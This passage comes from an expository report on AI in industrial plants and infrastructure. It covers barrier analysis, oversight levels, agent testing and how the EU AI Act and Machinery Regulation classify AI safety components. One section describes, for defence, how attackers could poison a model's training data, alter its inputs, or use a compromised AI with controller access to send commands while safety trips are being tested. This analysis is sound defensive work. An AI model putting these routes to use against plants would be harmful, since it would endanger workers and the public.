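The Norwegian approach gives engineers the clearest test, which is whether a barrier has its own way of detecting danger. The phrase "human in the loop" is vaguer and can hide a problem that Adelard identifies. As autonomy increases, people may be able to do little more than review logs and trends, so the systems that most need oversight can end up with the weakest oversight. Adelard proposes reducing the autonomy until people have adequate control.

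### Attention to major accidents

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, presented at the ESREL safety conference, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) of the Norwegian energy company Equinor say that companies introducing AI concentrate on information security and civil rights, and give too little systematic attention to major accidents such as large fires, explosions and spills. They also say that some assessments test only the model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions, and that some frameworks are so detailed that companies would struggle to apply them.

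This judgement is based on selected literature, without a count of how many assessments ignore major accidents, but it is plausible. Ringstad and colleagues also criticise treating the human as the final barrier and assuming that effective oversight is possible, a habit that affects the guidance above.

Ringstad and colleagues propose adding AI to the *bow-tie diagrams* that oil companies already use. These show the causes of an accident on the left, the dangerous event in the middle and the consequences on the right, with barriers along each path. For each barrier, engineers ask whether AI is part of it, monitors its condition or helps people operate it. In a gas leak, an AI system might close the isolation valves, track how quickly those valves close in tests, or sort the alarms in the control room. If one product does all three, a single software fault could impair the valves, hide their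 poor condition and mislead the operators. The diagram might reveal this risk, which a test of the model's accuracy would miss. Ringstad and colleagues say the approach still needs practical tools.

### Continuous assurance

A bow-tie diagram describes a plant as it was when engineers drew the diagram. DNV (2026) argues that one-time assurance is insufficient for AI because models, data and operating conditions change. It recommends that companies model the whole system, including its people and equipment, break the risks into manageable parts, and build an assurance case. For as long as the system runs, they should monitor it in real time, update the evidence and reassess the risks. DNV sells assurance services, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but drift in pipe-wall forecasts and daily retraining in cooling plants support it.

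Continuous assurance is possible without continuous retraining. CISA advises companies to keep refining models with new plant data, which should improve their accuracy. Adelard warns that any change to the data or training can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody can feasibly predict, even in situations unrelated to the change. Each new version therefore needs extensive retesting. A company that retrains weekly but takes three weeks to test a model will have to either release versions untested or discard most of them. It would do better to monitor the model continuously and retrain it only when the measurements show a need.

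### When a person should approve each action

CISA favours human involvement in decisions about critical operations because operators know the context, can correct errors and stay in practice for emergencies. The operator experiments give less reason for confidence about the errors. Some researchers would use approval more selectively. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match four kinds of oversight to different tasks in critical infrastructure, mainly according to response time, the consequences of an error and the complexity of the task:

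- Full automation suits tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds.
- Human supervision suits steady operation and predictive maintenance.
- Human approval suits decisions such as how to restore service after an outage.
- In a crisis, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works within them.

Putting all predictive maintenance under supervision seems too lenient, since a forecast that cancels an inspection should require human approval. The scheme is still more useful than one that considers only risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) assigns supervision to low-risk systems and active human involvement to medium- and high-risk ones. Its worked examples come from finance, education and healthcare. A grid fault, unlike a loan application, can't wait for a reviewer, and Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review can delay urgent decisions.

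Sharma and Pursiainen do not include reversibility in their criteria, but they should, because a company can tolerate AI mistakes that it can easily undo. The examples below show how reversibility combines with time and severity.

| Action | Time available | Worst plausible result | Reversible? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a cooling setpoint slightly | Minutes | Wasted electricity | Yes | Human supervision |
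| Restart a pump after maintenance | Hours | Injured technician | No | Human approval |
| Disconnect some customers to save the grid | Under a second | Needless local outage | Mostly | Automation within fixed limits |
| Relieve dangerous pressure in a vessel | Seconds | Explosion | No | Conventional safety system without AI |

CISA and Sharma and Pursiainen agree about most AI actions. CISA wants companies to limit unsupervised control but doesn't call for a ban, and Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation only if the design and safeguards ensure safety. They differ mainly over actions that are both dangerous and urgent. A person can't approve those in time, so the choice is between trusting the AI and building protection that doesn't depend on it.

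### Testing an agent that can act

An *AI agent* is software that can choose and start actions by itself. Trials of agents built on language models could provide good evidence about human approval, because the same agent can either advise an operator or send commands directly. Neither CISA nor Sharma and Pursiainen support their advice with such trials in a plant or simulator. The test in which a condition-monitoring agent did well on mostly healthy signals doesn't provide this evidence either, because the agent only judged whether there was a fault.

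A useful trial would test one agent on the same simulated upsets under different kinds of oversight. Suppose 100 of 1,000 upsets need a response within 20 seconds, and the agent proposes a dangerous command in 2% of cases, urgent or not. Operators take a minute to decide and miss 40% of the dangerous commands, roughly as the students with decision aids did.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands carried out | Responses that come too late |
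|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 20 | 0 |
| Operator approves everything | 8 | 100 |
| Operator approves only the non-urgent commands | 9 | 0 |
| Same, with an independent limit that stops 9 in 10 | 1 | 0 |

On these assumptions, selective approval is better than universal approval unless a dangerous command does more than about 80 times as much harm as a late response. The independent limit helps more than either form of approval. But the result depends heavily on how the agent handles urgent upsets. If it proposed dangerous commands in 10% of them, the break-even point would fall from about 80 to 17, and the case for universal approval would be much stronger. An average error rate across all upsets would hide this, so the trial needs a separate error rate for urgent ones.

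Testers also need to repeat each upset many times. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output, so an agent can pass a test and later fail the same test. If an upset leads to a dangerous command 5% of the time, testers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

### A compromised predictor and a compromised controller

An attacker can also cause AI errors deliberately, and the AI's role determines what the attacker can do. Someone who takes over a read-only predictor, such as the maintenance system in CISA's example, can make a worn bearing look healthy or flood the maintenance team with false warnings. They can't move a valve, and staff usually still have days to check the forecast.

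| Compromised system | What the attacker can do directly | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only predictor | Falsify forecasts and steal plant data | Inspections, independent readings, alarms and shutdowns |
| Adviser | Display harmful recommendations | An operator with independent readings, alarms and shutdowns |
| System that can write to controllers | Change speeds, valves or control logic | Limits and shutdowns that the system can't alter |

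The protection offered by read-only access depends on how it is enforced. If it is a setting on a user account, an attacker may be able to change the setting or use the same connection to reach other machines. A data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction, removes that route, but the forecasts can still be corrupted. Markussen and colleagues describe *data poisoning*, in which an attacker contaminates the training data so that the model learns false patterns, and attacks that make subtle changes to a model's inputs to produce wrong outputs. Someone who deleted the records of past bearing failures could spoil the forecasts without entering the plant's network.

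An attacker who takes over an AI system that can write to controllers gains the same access the system has. If the AI can only request a compressor speed, and a separate controller rejects anything below 80%, the attacker is held to the same limit. If the AI can rewrite the control logic, the attacker may be able to remove that limit. A company should therefore give the AI a connection that accepts only the few values it needs, and keep shutdown functions where neither the AI nor its network can change them.

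Deliberate attacks also undermine the protection-layer calculation, which assumes that failures coincide only by chance. Suppose technicians take a compressor's trip out of service for eight hours of testing a year. An accidental bad command has about a 0.1% chance of arriving during those hours, but an attacker who knows the testing schedule can send one then. The attacker might learn the schedule from the maintenance records that a read-only predictor uses. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan a more targeted attack, so even a predictor that can't control the plant may need strict access controls.

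After an attack on a predictive system, the company has to restore clean software and data, then review every inspection it postponed because of the forecasts. If the attacked system had write access, engineers also have to check the settings and logic of every controller the system could reach against a trusted copy before they restart the plant.

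## How EU law treats AI in machinery and infrastructure

CISA's guidance is voluntary, but two laws bind companies that supply AI or machines in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems in general. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers machines and the safety parts sold for them, and applies from 20 January 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended both laws through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

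The AI Act covers systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, but it doesn't set separate duties for each. The strictest duties depend mainly on whether the AI protects people. A predictive system that monitors for dangerous pressure can therefore face stricter rules than an autonomous one that reduces steam use.

### What counts as a safety component

Under the AI Act, a component of a product or AI system is a *safety component* if it meets either of two tests:

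- It performs a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

The Omnibus added the explanation of "safety function" in the first test. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, determines the intended purpose. The Omnibus also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, user assistance, automation, quality control and similar tasks, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

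The first test resembles the engineering meaning of a safety function, but the second is broader. An AI that sets a compressor's speed has no safety function, but it could still legally be a safety component if a wrong speed could injure someone. The limits of the second test are unclear, because almost any AI on a gas compressor could endanger people if every other safeguard also failed. A sensible reading would take independent safeguards into account, so that a speed controller backed by a reliable trip would not qualify, but the wording leaves this open.

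The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly. It can be software, but it must be designed or intended for a safety function and sold separately from the machine. The machine must also be able to run without the component or with an ordinary part in its place.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act reserves most of its technical requirements for *high-risk* systems. An AI system can become high-risk in two ways.

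The first route is through a regulated product, such as a lift or pressure equipment. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product must need a third-party *conformity assessment*, which shows that it meets the law's requirements. The third party is a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments. If the manufacturer may always assess the product itself, the AI isn't high-risk by this route.

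The second route is the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act. For critical infrastructure, the list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give systems that monitor water pressure as an example. Monitoring is a predictive task, so a system can be on the list even if a person decides how to respond. A provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but the provider must document its reasons and register the system.

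Under the infrastructure route, providers assess their own systems and never need a notified body. A supplier could therefore sell AI that protects a city's gas network without an outside assessment, while a safety device that uses machine learning to protect one machine may need one.

Chemical plants aren't on the infrastructure list, so even an AI like the one at Yokkaichi would probably be high-risk in the EU only if it counted as a safety component of a regulated product that needed third-party assessment. Data centres can count as critical digital infrastructure, but the duties wouldn't apply to an AI that only optimises their cooling unless its failure would endanger someone.

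### What a high-risk provider has to do

The AI Act sets the main duties in general terms. The right-hand column gives examples for an AI that advises the operators of a gas network.

| Duty | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test against limits set in advance | Choose a maximum rate of dangerous recommendations before testing |
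| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level and state the accuracy in the instructions | Give separate error rates for mild and very cold days |
| Logging | Record relevant events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Store each recommendation with its sensor readings and model version |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, reject and stop the system | Show pressure readings that the AI doesn't use |

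The gas company, as the user, has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so two providers could reasonably choose different minimums. It requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The operator experiments suggest that a warning in the manual would do little, even though it might seem to satisfy this requirement.

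The AI's role matters partly because oversight has to suit the system's autonomy, as well as its risks and setting. Operators might need more time to check an advisory system's recommendations, while an autonomous controller might need an automatic limit and a stop button.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on AI by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the AI Act.

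| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as infrastructure | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law together | Machinery law, with the AI Act used for classification |

The last change removes an overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but most of its duties no longer apply to that AI directly. Instead, the European Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers that a law gives it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate conformity assessment under the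 AI Act.

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for providers, including risk management, logging, oversight and incident reporting. If the Commission uses all the available time, manufacturers will work under the Machinery Regulation for more than 18 months without these additions.

The Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to copy the AI Act's duties for users. A factory might therefore have no specific duty to appoint a trained person to oversee a high-risk AI in a machine, although a gas company would have that duty for a high-risk AI that gives advice. General workplace-safety law would still apply to the factory.

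The AI Act also has a grace period for high-risk systems. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can go on selling units of the same model as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The adviser's provider could sell the first copy in November 2027 and hundreds more in 2029 without meeting the new duties. It is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as a significant design change, though from an assurance point of view it should.

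### Self-evolving safety components

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation sorts the riskier products into two parts. A notified body must assess products in Part A by examining a sample of the design, auditing the manufacturer's quality system or checking each unit. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. For products in neither part, manufacturers do their own assessment.

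Two of Part A's six categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the learning system, not the whole machine.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The blog Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the much more common models that are trained before sale and then stay fixed.

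The wording favours the narrow reading, since a fixed model's behaviour doesn't evolve. The drafting history also favours it, because the European Commission originally proposed a category for all software that ensures safety functions, "including AI systems", and the final text is narrower.

The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. The European Commission wanted new rules partly because it was concerned about whether manufacturers could fully assess machine-learning risks before sale, which is difficult for fixed models too. The narrow reading would also leave little in the category, since the Regulation forbids changes during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation. EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace-safety agency, describes the Regulation as covering AI modules that use "learning techniques" to ensure safety functions. That could include fixed models, but the description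 is only a summary. The narrow reading still seems slightly stronger, but a manufacturer with a fixed model should ask a notified body or the national authority before relying on that reading.

The Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems with varying levels of autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Where software ensures a safety function, these systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Every control system must also be able to log which versions of safety software are uploaded and keep that record for five years. These logs would help settle disputes about, for example, which model version ran during a trial.

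### The harmonised standards are late

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, manufacturers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An international standard such as ISO 10218 doesn't give this presumption by itself.

Delayed standards were one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. In May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised machinery manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones were published. It also advised them to consider the state of science and technology to reduce their liability.

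Until harmonised AI standards exist under machinery law, the Omnibus lets manufacturers follow those published under the AI Act to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. This helps only once the AI Act standards are available. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with both sets of rules.

The delay affects manufacturers of products in Part B, who can assess them themselves only if a suitable harmonised standard exists and must otherwise use a notified body.

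### Classifying four systems

Three questions are enough for a first classification:

1. Does the AI have a safety purpose, or would its failure endanger someone?
2. Is it part of a machine, or does it help to run infrastructure on the AI Act's list?
3. If it is part of a machine, does that machine or component need third-party assessment?

Suppose a factory uses AI to schedule bearing repairs on a compressor but keeps its conventional vibration trip and normal inspections. The AI is meant to save time and money, and if it misses a fault, the compressor is about as safe as it was before the AI was introduced. The AI is probably not a safety component, so the high-risk duties would not apply.

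The answer is less certain if the factory cancels inspections because of the forecast, since a missed fault could endanger someone. On a public gas network, the infrastructure route could also apply. If the gas company connected the forecast to a trip, it would change the AI's purpose and could take on the provider's legal duties. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier would then have to share documentation and known limitations, and give access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A buyer should therefore look for such a clause before planning to add a trip.

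An AI adviser for a gas network recommends valve positions and pressures, and an operator approves them. Gas supply is on the AI Act's list of high-risk areas, so classification depends on whether the adviser is a safety component. If the provider sells it to prevent dangerous pressure, it is a safety component and very likely high-risk. The exemption for minor tasks would be hard to claim, because the advice directly influences the operator's decision.

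If the provider sells the adviser only to save compressor energy, whether it is a safety component depends on what a bad recommendation could do. Too much pressure could damage a pipe, and too little could put out flames in old appliances, which might leak gas when the pressure returns. If independent controls reliably prevent both, the provider has a good argument that the adviser isn't a safety component. Operator approval alone is a weaker argument, given how many students followed wrong advice in the experiments.

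In some robots, a learned policy chooses the arm's movements, and a separate conventional safety controller with a laser scanner stops the arm before it reaches anyone. The policy doesn't ensure a safety function, so it doesn't put the robot in Part A. The policy might still meet the AI Act's second test, for example if it could make the arm drop a heavy part on someone, but it would be high-risk only if the robot needed third-party assessment for another reason.

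The manufacturer still has to make the whole robot safe. The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in the control logic don't lead to hazardous situations and that the machine doesn't drop or throw what it is holding. The classification would change if the manufacturer relied on the policy to slow the robot near people or to keep sharp tools away from them, because the policy would then perform a safety function.

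A machine-learning system that detects people and stops a machine clearly has a safety function. If it keeps learning after sale, it belongs in Part A and a notified body must assess it, whether the manufacturer sells it separately or builds it into a machine.

If the model is fixed, the detector's classification depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". The broad reading keeps it in Part A. Under the narrow reading, a separately sold detector falls into Part B, which includes protective devices that detect people, but its manufacturer would still need a notified body until a harmonised standard covered learned detectors.

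A fixed detector built into a machine is the hardest case. On the narrow reading, it isn't in Part A, and it may not be in Part B either because it isn't sold separately. Unless the machine belongs to another listed category, the manufacturer could then assess the detector without a third party. Two factories could therefore use the same model to protect people, even though only one of their detectors had a third-party assessment.

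| System | Safety component under the AI Act? | Notified body? | Main law and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, with trip and inspections kept | Probably not | No | No high-risk duties |
| Gas adviser sold to save energy | Uncertain | No | AI Act from 2 December 2027, if high-risk |
| Robot policy behind a safety controller | Uncertain | Not because of the policy | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 |
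| Learned person-detector | Yes | Yes if it keeps learning, otherwise uncertain | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, with any high-risk additions by 2 August 2028 |

### Whether dangerous advice escapes the rules

One objection to this approach is that an AI system that gives harmful advice may avoid the strictest duties. Providers decide a product's intended purpose, so they have an incentive to describe it as an energy optimisation tool even if operators use it to make safety decisions.

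The second test is the best reply because it covers AI whose failure would endanger people, however the provider describes the system. But the test refers to failure or malfunction, and a learned model can give bad advice while running as designed. Suppose an advisory model was trained on mild winters and recommends too little pressure during a severe frost. If "failure" means only a software fault, this error might not count. A regulator should treat a dangerously wrong output as a failure, whatever caused it.

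Other laws still apply to AI that only gives advice. For example, the EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to prevent major accidents, whether a person or an AI recommends the valve settings. But it doesn't entitle them to the test results and logs that the AI Act would require from the AI's provider.

### Whether the rules keep useful protection off the market

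The opposite objection is that the law puts the heaviest burden on AI that could prevent injuries. Suppose 1,000 machines with conventional scanners injure ten people a year, mostly in places the scanners can't see. If a learned detector would prevent half of those injuries, a year's delay in approving it would result in five avoidable injuries. A small manufacturer might also decide that the assessment costs more than the detector would earn.

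However, people change their behaviour when they trust a safety device. If the factories removed the scanners and relied on a detector that missed people in unfamiliar clothing, injuries could rise well above ten. An outside assessment is worth more when the detector replaces existing protection than when it only adds to it. TR 5469 allows for this difference, but the Machinery Regulation has no clear equivalent, so a manufacturer may face the same assessment in both cases.

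The EU has some ways to reduce the delay. The Omnibus lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery once they adopt national rules for such tests. The Commission can also move a category from Part A to Part B. A category can be placed in Part A because, among other reasons, it lacks harmonised standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain, so better standards and test methods for learned detectors would strengthen the case for moving them to Part B.
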